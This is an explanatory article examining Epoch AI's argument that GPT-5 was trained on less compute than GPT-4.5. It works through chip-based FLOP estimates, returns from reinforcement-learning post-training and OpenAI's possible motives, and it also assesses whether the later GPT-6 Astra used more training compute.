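# Epoch AI's analysis of why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

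## What did Epoch AI claim about GPT-5, and how could outsiders estimate its compute?

GPT-5 is a large language model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Each earlier model in the GPT series had taken more computation to train than the one before it. In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, published on 26 September 2025, four researchers argued that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, which was released that February. They attributed the drop to the high returns from a newer kind of training on a smaller model, and to pressure to release quickly. They expected the reversal to be brief and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

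Epoch AI is an independent nonprofit research institute, founded in 2021, that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centers. Yafah Edelman, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Jaime Sevilla and Anson Ho wrote its analysis of GPT-5's training compute, according to *AI software progress*, an index of Epoch AI's publications. The analysis appeared in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts express their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's. OpenAI does not publish the training compute of GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, so every figure for them is an outside estimate.

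Compute is short for computation. Researchers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They write the totals in powers of ten, so 1e26 FLOP means 10 to the power 26 operations, or a hundred million billion billion.

Training has two stages, pre-training and post-training. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of data. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Most of these tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, have answers that can be checked. A reasoning model has learned through RL to work through a problem at length before it answers. Inference is running a trained model to produce output.

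Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 counts the compute used for pre-training and post-training in the final training run, but not for experiments or trial runs. Until about 2024, outsiders could ignore post-training when estimating this total, because developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. With reasoning models, they can no longer ignore it, which makes the total harder to estimate.

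### The hundredfold pattern

Epoch AI says that OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT. OpenAI's staff have described this as their own convention. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, quotes one of them as saying that "each major number of GPT" stood for "a 100x increment", in notes on a recorded conversation about pre-training GPT-4.5. A half step such as GPT-4.5 would then be a tenfold increase, because two tenfold increases multiply to 100.

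All these comparisons use GPT-4 as their baseline. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the Substack writer tmychow tries several methods and estimates that GPT-4's pre-training took 2.5e25 FLOP. One method uses the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. GPT-4 reportedly had 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens of data, and 6 × 2.8e11 × 1.3e13 is about 2e25. Another method uses the hardware. About 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, running for 90 days at 33% of their peak speed of 3.12e14 operations per second, also perform about 2e25 operations. A further check multiplies GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP by 100 to get 3e25, but this assumes the hundredfold increase that one might want to test.

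Epoch AI also puts GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run. The agreement adds only limited confidence, because all of these inputs are leaks or second-hand reports. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a class whose 90% range extends to a factor of 31 in either direction. That range describes the whole class, and few people who follow the subject would expect the GPT-4 estimate to be that far off, but the baseline is still uncertain.

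Another step on this scale would have taken GPT-5 to 1e27 FLOP or beyond. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, uses the figure of 1e27 and quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, as saying that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips. Before GPT-5 came out, AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* predicted that OpenAI would use around $2 billion worth of compute on it, or about 1e27 FLOP, 50 times as much as on GPT-4. The group's leading guess was that GPT-5 would be GPT-4.5, or a new model of similar size, with a lot more RL. Epoch's later estimate for GPT-5 is a twentieth of that forecast.

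### GPT-4.5, from its chips

Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware used to train GPT-4.5 than about the model itself. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, that the training run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024, and that renting each chip cost $1.50 to $3 per hour. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, meaning Epoch saw an 80% chance that the true value was within it. Epoch based the chip count on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate.

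Epoch used these ranges to work out a cost in dollars. Getting to FLOP takes two more numbers. One is the chip's peak speed, which is 9.89e14 operations per second at the number format usual in training; Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this value for the H800, a variant with the same peak speed as the H100. The other is utilization, the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. The formula is then:

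training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Utilization | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| **Training compute** | **9.2e25 FLOP** | **2.6e26 FLOP** | **7.0e26 FLOP** |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2 | $3 |
| **Cost** | **$130 million** | **$370 million** | **$1.2 billion** |

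The middle values for chips and days are geometric means, which are the same factor away from both ends of the range, and $2 is the general market price that Epoch cites. The outer columns exaggerate the uncertainty because each assumes that every input is at its extreme at once. If the three inputs vary independently on a logarithmic scale, and 30% and 50% are also treated as 10th and 90th percentiles, the 80% range for the product narrows to about 1.4e26 to 4.7e26 FLOP. Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5, "above 1e26", is therefore cautious given its own inputs.

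Other evidence fits. Ten times GPT-4's compute, the half step in OpenAI's convention, is about 2e26. On the money side, Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million that went into Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. (The same article uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training in a worked example, but as a round number for illustration.)

The chip count is the weakest input. According to Lockwood's notes, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute to train GPT-4.5, so the company had to use several. An estimate that relies on one site in Arizona could therefore miss chips elsewhere and be too low. Chips in separate clusters may also spend more time waiting for one another, which lowers utilization and could offset some of that error.

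Epoch's own data also conflict. A list of large models from mid-2025 has GPT-4.5 at only 6.4e25 FLOP, with the label "low-precision". That number appears to come from benchmark scores, which Epoch AI falls back on when a developer discloses too little. Epoch fits a curve of score against training compute for models whose compute is public, then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which would be enough to raise 6.4e25 to 1.4e26.

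Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to GPT-4.5's compute. The AI Futures Project noted that GPT-4.5 did relatively badly on benchmarks and that the much cheaper GPT-4.1 broadly outdid it. If a model scores low for its size, an estimate based on its scores will make it look smaller than it is. The estimate also depends on which models are used for comparison. tmychow compared GPT-4.5 with Meta's Llama 3 family and found GPT-4.5's scores on or above the trend for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. Epoch had fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3, and the same score implies less compute when the comparison models are more efficient. The evidence from the cluster is more direct and deserves more weight.

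### GPT-5, from much less

Nobody outside OpenAI has comparable evidence about GPT-5's cluster. Epoch AI also declined to estimate reasoning models' training compute from benchmark scores, because these models do extra computation at inference and their scores may relate to training compute differently. Outsiders are left to guess the pre-training compute and add something for RL.

In a social media thread, Epoch estimated GPT-5's training compute at a median of about 5e25 FLOP. The total combines an assumed amount of pre-training with RL worth between 10% and 200% of that amount, so RL could account for anywhere from about 9% to two-thirds of all the training compute.

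If RL used 45% as much compute as pre-training, the geometric middle of Epoch's range, then a total of 5e25 FLOP implies about 3.5e25 FLOP of pre-training. That is close to the 3.8e25 that Epoch AI lists for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. By the six-operations rule, a model with 100 billion active parameters would use 3.5e25 FLOP to train on 58 trillion tokens, though many other combinations of model size and data would give the same total. Outsiders usually infer the parameter count from a model's speed and price, but they have no similar evidence for the amount of training data. For instance, GPT-4.5 cost 10 to 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, from which the AI Futures Project guessed that it was about five times as large.

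If pre-training is held at 3.5e25 FLOP and only the RL share varies, GPT-5's total ranges from about 3.8e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. The top of that range just reaches the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5. The ranges meet only if OpenAI used twice as much compute on GPT-5's RL as on its pre-training, and also trained GPT-4.5 on the smallest plausible cluster, for the shortest plausible time, at poor utilization. The pre-training figure is also uncertain, which widens the overlap by an amount that is hard to estimate.

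Epoch AI wrote that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more training compute than GPT-5. We can test this by applying the error bands from Epoch's database to the median estimate for GPT-5, then comparing the result with the cluster estimate for GPT-4.5. If the GPT-5 figure is accurate to within a factor of 3 with 90% confidence (Epoch's "confident" class), the chance that GPT-4.5 used more compute is about 98%. The chance falls to about 86% with a factor of 10 (the "likely" class) and 78% with a factor of 31 (for speculative estimates). GPT-5 belongs in one of the two looser classes, so "likely" describes the evidence better than "very likely". Nearly all of this confidence comes from the cluster estimate for GPT-4.5. If we use the old figure of 6.4e25 instead, the chance is little better than 50%.

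The weaker claim, that GPT-5 fell far short of the hundredfold pattern, is more likely to be right, because Epoch's median estimate would have to be 20 times too low for GPT-5 to have reached even 1e27 FLOP.

### What the count leaves out

A FLOP total doesn't measure how long the chips were busy. RL takes a lot of chip time per FLOP because the model has to generate its attempts token by token, and chips run well below their peak speed while it does so. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5% to 20% for RL in their main text, and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, a GPT-5 with RL compute at 45% of pre-training would have needed about 68 million H100-hours, against 184 million in the middle case for GPT-4.5. With RL at 200%, it would have needed about 218 million. GPT-5 might therefore have taken more chip time than GPT-4.5, and so cost more, even though it used fewer FLOP.

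Experiments are a much bigger omission. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Both figures are rough and come from press reports of OpenAI's finances. The 2024 figure combines $3 billion for training with $2 billion for research compute. Epoch got the $2 billion by doubling a $1 billion charge, assuming OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years.

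The $9 billion budget also covered all of 2025, and GPT-5 came out two-thirds of the way through the year, so part of the money must have paid for its successors. Still, the growth in hardware supports the same conclusion as the budget. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and that about half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training. Half of the stock at the end of 2025 is more than twice the entire stock a year earlier.

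Final training runs use a small part of an AI company's research compute. Denain and Wu attribute about $500 million, or 9.6%, of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 to the final runs of released models, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. According to Lockwood's notes, a member of OpenAI's staff said GPT-4.5 had "a number of very large de-risking runs", which are trial runs that don't produce a product.

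Final runs also made up a minority of spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. From spending the companies disclosed when they went public in January 2026, Denain and Wu put the shares at 22.6% and 12.3%, respectively. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

Training data written by another model is the hardest item to account for in a compute total. A developer can have a large model produce solutions to hard problems and then train a smaller model on them, a technique known as distillation. The AI Futures Project suspected that OpenAI did this routinely with its strongest models. Epoch AI asked, but did not answer, whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

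Existing rules do not settle whether a teacher model's compute counts toward the training compute of a model trained on its output. Epoch AI counts the compute of a pre-trained model that a developer builds into a new one, but a teacher that only supplies text is not built in. This line is a little arbitrary, since the attempts a model writes during its own RL count as training, while solutions another model wrote for it in advance do not. A narrow rule would add only the inference compute used to produce the data. This would change little for GPT-5, because a teacher with 500 billion active parameters, at two operations per parameter per token, would use about 1e24 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, a fiftieth of GPT-5's estimated total. A broad rule would add the compute from the teacher's whole training run. If GPT-4.5 supplied any of GPT-5's training data, GPT-5 would then have more training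 compute than GPT-4.5 by definition, however small its own run had been.

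## Why would OpenAI train its new flagship on less compute?

More training compute usually makes a better model, but OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training offered more improvement per dollar than pre-training, and that OpenAI could not yet scale post-training far enough to use as much compute as GPT-4.5 had. Outsiders can check the first claim against published scores and experiments, but there is much less evidence for the second, which depends on what OpenAI's managers wanted and what they were short of.

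### Cheaper gains from post-training

Before reasoning models, post-training used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI argues that from about then, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. It was also far cheaper. If a developer spends $100 on pre-training and $1 on post-training, tripling the pre-training costs another $200, while tripling the post-training costs another $2.

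Epoch illustrates the saving with GPT-4.5. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training it and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, OpenAI could get the same overall performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. These are round numbers, well below what Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 really cost. They also don't describe GPT-5, since they put post-training at a tenth of pre-training, the bottom of the range Epoch assumed for GPT-5's RL.

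Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI, had made the same argument when GPT-4.5 came out. In a thread quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), he wrote that o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems, and that pre-training therefore "isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025". The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) mostly fit his argument. They include results for o3-mini, a reasoning model that tmychow describes as 50 times cheaper than GPT-4.5.

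| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (multilingual knowledge) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

The cheap model did much better in mathematics and on one of the two coding tests, but much worse on the other. Whether reasoning can replace pre-training therefore depends a good deal on the task.

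### Where the tenfold figure comes from

The claim that reasoning methods can replace nine-tenths of a model's pre-training comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which Anson Ho and Arden Berg published in August 2025. They asked how much more pre-training a model would have needed to score as well as its reasoning counterpart. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for one family of models, such as the GPT series. They then found the pre-training compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the non-reasoning model's pre-training compute. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain.

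The gain for o1 over GPT-4o was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Ho and Berg repeated the estimate with several versions of o1 and o3, two competition mathematics benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

That is a wide range, and the method has other problems. Ho and Berg had to guess which models form a pair. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. They had few models to fit the curves to, and they ignored other improvements in training methods, which could make the gain look too small. The benchmarks also favor reasoning models because the answers are easy to check. In Epoch's wider collection, about 10% of benchmarks, including a test of creative writing, showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

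Much of the gain also comes from letting the model think for longer when it answers. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking on and off, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. The two contributions multiply, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so a developer who reduces pre-training compute this way loses some of that saving each time someone uses the model.

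Ho and Berg measured what reasoning adds to a given model. Epoch's article on GPT-5 also uses their number as the amount of pre-training a developer can leave out, which works only if the reasoning methods do as well on a smaller model. That is a small assumption here, because GPT-4o is close to that size. Ten times its estimated 3.8e25 FLOP is 3.8e26, which is more than the middle estimate of 2.6e26 for GPT-4.5. A model with GPT-4o's pre-training and good reasoning training should therefore at least match GPT-4.5 on these benchmarks.

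### How far RL can go

Toby Ord disputes that tripling RL compute is worth as much as tripling pre-training compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), he argues that RL gives very poor returns and looked good only because developers started from so little of it.

Ord, of the University of Oxford, began with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. They plot the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against RL compute and inference compute respectively. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. A later chart for o3 fits this rate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

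Ord then converted this into an equivalent increase in pre-training. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, had found that using 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as using 100 times more training compute. If RL needs twice as many powers of ten as inference for the same gain, a millionfold increase in RL compute matches a 1,000-fold increase in inference, and therefore about a 100-fold increase in pre-training, which is the step from one whole-number GPT generation to the next.

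On these figures, tripling RL compute helps about as much as raising pre-training compute by 44%, much less than Epoch claimed. Epoch's conclusion still holds, though. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, tripling it adds about 2% to the total, against 44% for the equivalent increase in pre-training, so RL still needs only about a twentieth of the extra compute for the same gain. Ord and Epoch disagree about when this advantage ends. For Ord, a given percentage increase in RL helps a third as much as the same increase in pre-training, so RL stops being the better use of compute once it reaches a third of pre-training, or a quarter of the total. For Epoch, that happens when the two are equal. The middle of Epoch's range for GPT-5, with RL at 45% of pre-training, lies between these points.

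Ord's cost calculations support the same point. Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute increases the total cost by less than a tenth, but once RL has caught up with pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In the original October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected one more low-cost tenfold increase in RL after GPT-5, and the November paper allows for a hundredfold one.

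The weak point in Ord's case is the data, which come from a few launch charts and mostly from one mathematics competition. The slope on such a chart also depends on how the developer does RL, and developers were still learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this directly. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL, mainly on mathematics problems with a model of 8 billion parameters, and found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

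gain so far = (ceiling − starting score) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute used, C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. When fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the formula closely predicted the second half.

The ceiling varies with the method. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% of problems solved. The ceiling is also higher for larger models. Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, beat the smaller model's score using a sixth of the RL compute. For a given model and set of tasks, though, more RL compute eventually adds almost nothing. With B at 2, close to what Khatri and colleagues measured for their best method, a model has made 90% of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

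In 2026, researchers began to study how to divide a compute budget between pre-training and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess, because training on it takes little compute and every move can be checked. The researchers pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL on chess puzzles, and fitted a formula to 36 combinations of pre-training and RL. The best share for RL rose with the budget, from about 20% of total compute for a model of 50 million parameters to 28% for one of 680 million. With small budgets, starting RL early wasn't worthwhile, because extra RL could not make up for weak pre-training.

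That range includes the one-quarter that follows from Ord's figures. The methods are unrelated, so the agreement is mildly reassuring, but even the largest budget in the chess extrapolation is about 50,000 times smaller than the estimate for GPT-5. The pattern may also change with scale. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in a simplified mathematical model, RL's share of the best split can rise or fall as the budget grows.

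Their model does show why RL needs a good starting point. A model earns a reward only if it gets every step of a task right, so if it gets each step right with probability P, it succeeds on a T-step task with probability P^T. For a task of six yes-or-no steps, a model that guesses at random succeeds once in 64 attempts and learns almost nothing from the rest. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about half of its attempts.

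### Had pre-training stopped working?

A simpler explanation for the smaller run would be that OpenAI had found more pre-training no longer helped. Many people drew this conclusion from GPT-4.5, and Axios wrote that pre-training "may have hit a wall". OpenAI's own statements were mixed. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told Big Technology that the model was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm", while Sam Altman, its chief executive, warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's technical paper at first described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model", and the company deleted the line within hours.

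The best evidence against a scaling wall is tmychow's comparison with Llama 3, in which GPT-4.5 performed on or above the trend for its compute. Meta released the eight models in that comparison within eight months, so improvements in method should have distorted the trend very little. Still, eight models from another company are weak grounds for extrapolating to GPT-4.5. OpenAI's own scores are consistent with this result, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all five benchmarks in the table above.

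tmychow argues that GPT-4.5 could be on trend and still disappoint because of the models OpenAI had released since GPT-4. Better post-training had already produced much of the improvement that people expected from the next big model, and reasoning models had then gone further. Pre-training still brought its usual gains for the money, but by 2025 spending on post-training brought more, which is also Epoch's argument. I know of no public evidence for the stronger claim that pre-training had stopped working.

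### Why not spend the savings?

High returns to post-training don't by themselves explain a smaller training run, because a company could spend as much as before and get a much better model. OpenAI could have done RL on GPT-4.5 itself, or continued RL on a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. When it released GPT-4.5, OpenAI even hinted at doing RL on its larger models, writing that such models would become "an even stronger foundation for reasoning".

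According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time, experiment compute and data to train GPT-5 on more compute. RL takes a lot of trial and error, which is slower on a large model because the model has to work through its RL environments (sets of tasks with tools and a way of scoring attempts) and each attempt takes more compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes model size as competing with the number of attempts, their length and the number of updates for the same compute budget.

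OpenAI seems to have had enough compute for a final RL run that gave GPT-4.5 as many attempts as GPT-5 probably had. Suppose GPT-4.5 was five times as large as GPT-4o, as the AI Futures Project guessed, and GPT-5 was about GPT-4o's size. The run would then take about 8e25 FLOP, or about three months on 100,000 H100s at 10% utilization. OpenAI had several times that many chips, and the result of Khatri and colleagues suggests that a larger model might need less RL to reach the same score. Epoch's answer therefore has to depend on the experiments before the final run. That is plausible, as final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, but nobody outside the company knows how many experiments GPT-4.5 would have needed.

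The case against continuing to train a small model is stronger. To bring the total up to 2.6e26 FLOP, OpenAI would have needed about 14 times as much RL as in the middle estimate for GPT-5. That would have taken nearly nine months on 100,000 H100s, but GPT-5 came out only about five months after GPT-4.5. Repeating the same tasks would also have brought the model close to its ceiling, so OpenAI would have needed many new tasks, and good ones take time to design and collect.

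A larger pre-training run, with RL afterwards, would have taken longer still. Josh You of Epoch estimated in *Transformer* that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and called that "pretty irresponsible" given the company's other needs for them.

This matters only if OpenAI was in a hurry. Epoch thinks it was, because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding and many people had expected a "GPT-5" as early as November 2023. Epoch suspects that GPT-4.5 was an attempt at GPT-5. Speaking to Transformer, You went further, saying that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (an informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

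Public scores support the part about coding. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) reports that the model scored 45% on a coding test from the makers of Aider, a coding tool, against 60% to 65% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had just released. By August, GPT-5 had scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, nearly double GPT-4.5's 38.0%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025).

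The claim that this problem decided the size of the training run is an inference. Josh You was giving an opinion about what OpenAI thought. The Transformer article is also not independent support for Epoch's analysis, because You gave feedback on Epoch's draft and the Transformer journalist copy-edited it.

### The cost of running a large model

OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to run. The price lists in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* and OpenAI's *GPT-5* show how far apart the two models were:

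| Price per million tokens | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $75 | $1.25 | 60 |
| Output | $150 | $10 | 15 |

Prices include a profit margin and are only a rough guide to costs. The price gap per answer is also smaller than the gap per token, because a reasoning model produces many more tokens per answer. At these prices, 500 tokens of output from GPT-4.5 cost 7.5 cents, and 10,000 tokens from GPT-5, most of them spent on reasoning, cost 10 cents. But if OpenAI had built a reasoning model on GPT-4.5, the same 10,000 tokens would have cost $1.50 at GPT-4.5's price.

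Epoch AI mentions inference costs in a footnote and doubts that they mattered much, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one. High running costs therefore need not stop a company from training a large model, but they may still have played a part here. Distillation would have added another stage to a project that, according to Epoch, was already short of time, and the large model would still have had to run inference to generate all its own attempts during RL.

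tmychow argues that as reasoning gets longer, it will eventually be cheaper to run a larger model that needs fewer tokens to reach the answer. In 2025, however, OpenAI was clearly worried about what GPT-4.5 cost to run. At launch, it called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and said it was therefore considering whether to keep offering it to developers while building future models. Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5. This is more direct evidence of OpenAI's thinking than anything Epoch cites for market pressure, and it suggests that Epoch should have given the cost of inference more than a footnote.

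## Was Epoch right that GPT-6 would use more compute?

Epoch AI thought the conditions behind GPT-5's small training run would soon pass. Post-training had started from so little compute that developers could multiply it many times without adding much to the total. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, Epoch AI noted, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. It expected training compute to grow faster once RL made up a large part of the total, and concluded that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

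### Why cheap growth in RL had to end

The argument is mostly arithmetic. If RL uses r times as much compute as pre-training, tripling RL compute multiplies the total by (1 + 3r) / (1 + r).

| RL compute, with pre-training as 1 | Total before | Total after tripling RL | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 10 | 11 | 31 | 182% |

Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase RL compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and to ten times as much in a year. If it was at 1% when o1 was released in September 2024, it would have reached 100% in May 2025. OpenAI seems to have scaled RL more slowly. The middle of Epoch's range for GPT-5, with RL at 45% of pre-training in August 2025, implies a tenfold increase about every seven months. Even at that pace, RL would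 have matched pre-training in two or three more months.

The faster pace could not have lasted. If RL compute had kept growing tenfold every four months from GPT-5's level, a model released in September 2026 would have needed nearly 3e28 FLOP of RL. At 10% utilization, all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would take about five years to perform that much computation. Epoch expected such growth to last not much more than a year.

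RL alone could still have taken GPT-6 past GPT-4.5's training compute before then. This required a 14-fold increase in RL compute, which would have taken five months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one. Epoch's prediction was about total training compute, so it did not require a return to larger pre-training runs. In a footnote, Epoch named both further pre-training and further RL as possible sources of growth.

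OpenAI was also about to have many more GPUs, the chips used for training. Sam Altman had promised "well over 1 million GPUs" by the end of 2025, though Epoch suspected this included older types. OpenAI's stock of chips had kept growing while its training runs had not, so a larger run would take a smaller share of that stock than before.

Epoch also gave reasons why it might be wrong. High-quality text for pre-training might run short, or developers might not be able to build RL environments fast enough. The answer could also depend on how training compute is defined, if a large model generated much of a smaller one's training data. And even if compute growth returned to its earlier trend, Epoch thought it might not stay there for long.

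### OpenAI's largest training run

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the company said it had trained the model in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it the company's first run on that many GPUs. When asked whether Astra was a new pre-train, meaning a model pre-trained afresh rather than built on an earlier one, he said OpenAI was not discussing internal details or architecture.

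In a more specific Chinese news report, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, 吕 (2026) writes that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said at a briefing before the launch that the company had used the 100,000 GPUs for pre-training. The report paraphrases Clark in translation, and journalists sometimes use "pre-training" loosely for training in general. But the claim fits OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, which credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

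### From chips to FLOP

OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size, but the chip count is enough for a rough calculation with the formula used for GPT-4.5. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the chips as Grace Blackwell. (The article describes them as server racks, but 100,000 racks of 72 GPUs each would hold 7.2 million GPUs.) A Blackwell GPU peaks at about 2.5e15 operations per second in the number format usually used for training, roughly two and a half times the speed of an H100. The cluster was therefore equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, four times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's cluster.

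The length of the training run is the main unknown. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as the end of April 2026, so some training must have happened in the four months between then and the release. Training may have started before the cutoff, because developers can add recent data late in a run. *GPT 6*, a page on the tracking site LifeArchitect.ai, quotes Altman as saying on 12 March that OpenAI was using Abilene, the Stargate site in Texas, to train what he expected to be the best model in the world. The page guesses that he meant GPT-6, but he could have meant GPT-5.5, which came out in April. If he meant Astra, its training had begun by 12 March and, given the cutoff, lasted at least seven weeks.

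The table below is calculated from these inputs and is not a published estimate. It assumes that 50 to 150 days is plausible and, as before, that utilization is 30% to 50%.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 50 | 90 | 150 |
| Utilization | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| **Training compute** | **3.2e26 FLOP** | **7.8e26 FLOP** | **1.6e27 FLOP** |

The middle figure is three times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 and about 16 times Epoch's median for GPT-5. All three columns could be too low, because OpenAI said "more than" 100,000 GPUs, any RL done on other chips would add to the total, and the peak speed doubles if OpenAI used 8-bit numbers for most of the work.

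The calculation fails, however, if the GPUs spent most of their time on RL. At 10% utilization, 90 days on the same cluster gives only 1.9e26 FLOP, less than the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. Clark's reported remark is therefore important, because pre-training uses the chips efficiently enough to match GPT-4.5 in about a month.

### How well the prediction held up

Epoch was almost certainly right. GPT-4.5 is one of the runs that OpenAI was comparing Astra with, so OpenAI has confirmed the prediction if "largest" refers to FLOP, though "largest" might instead refer to the number of chips or the cost. Even without OpenAI's statement, if the cluster mostly did pre-training, treating the outer columns of the table as 10th and 90th percentiles gives about a 95% chance that Astra used more training compute than GPT-4.5.

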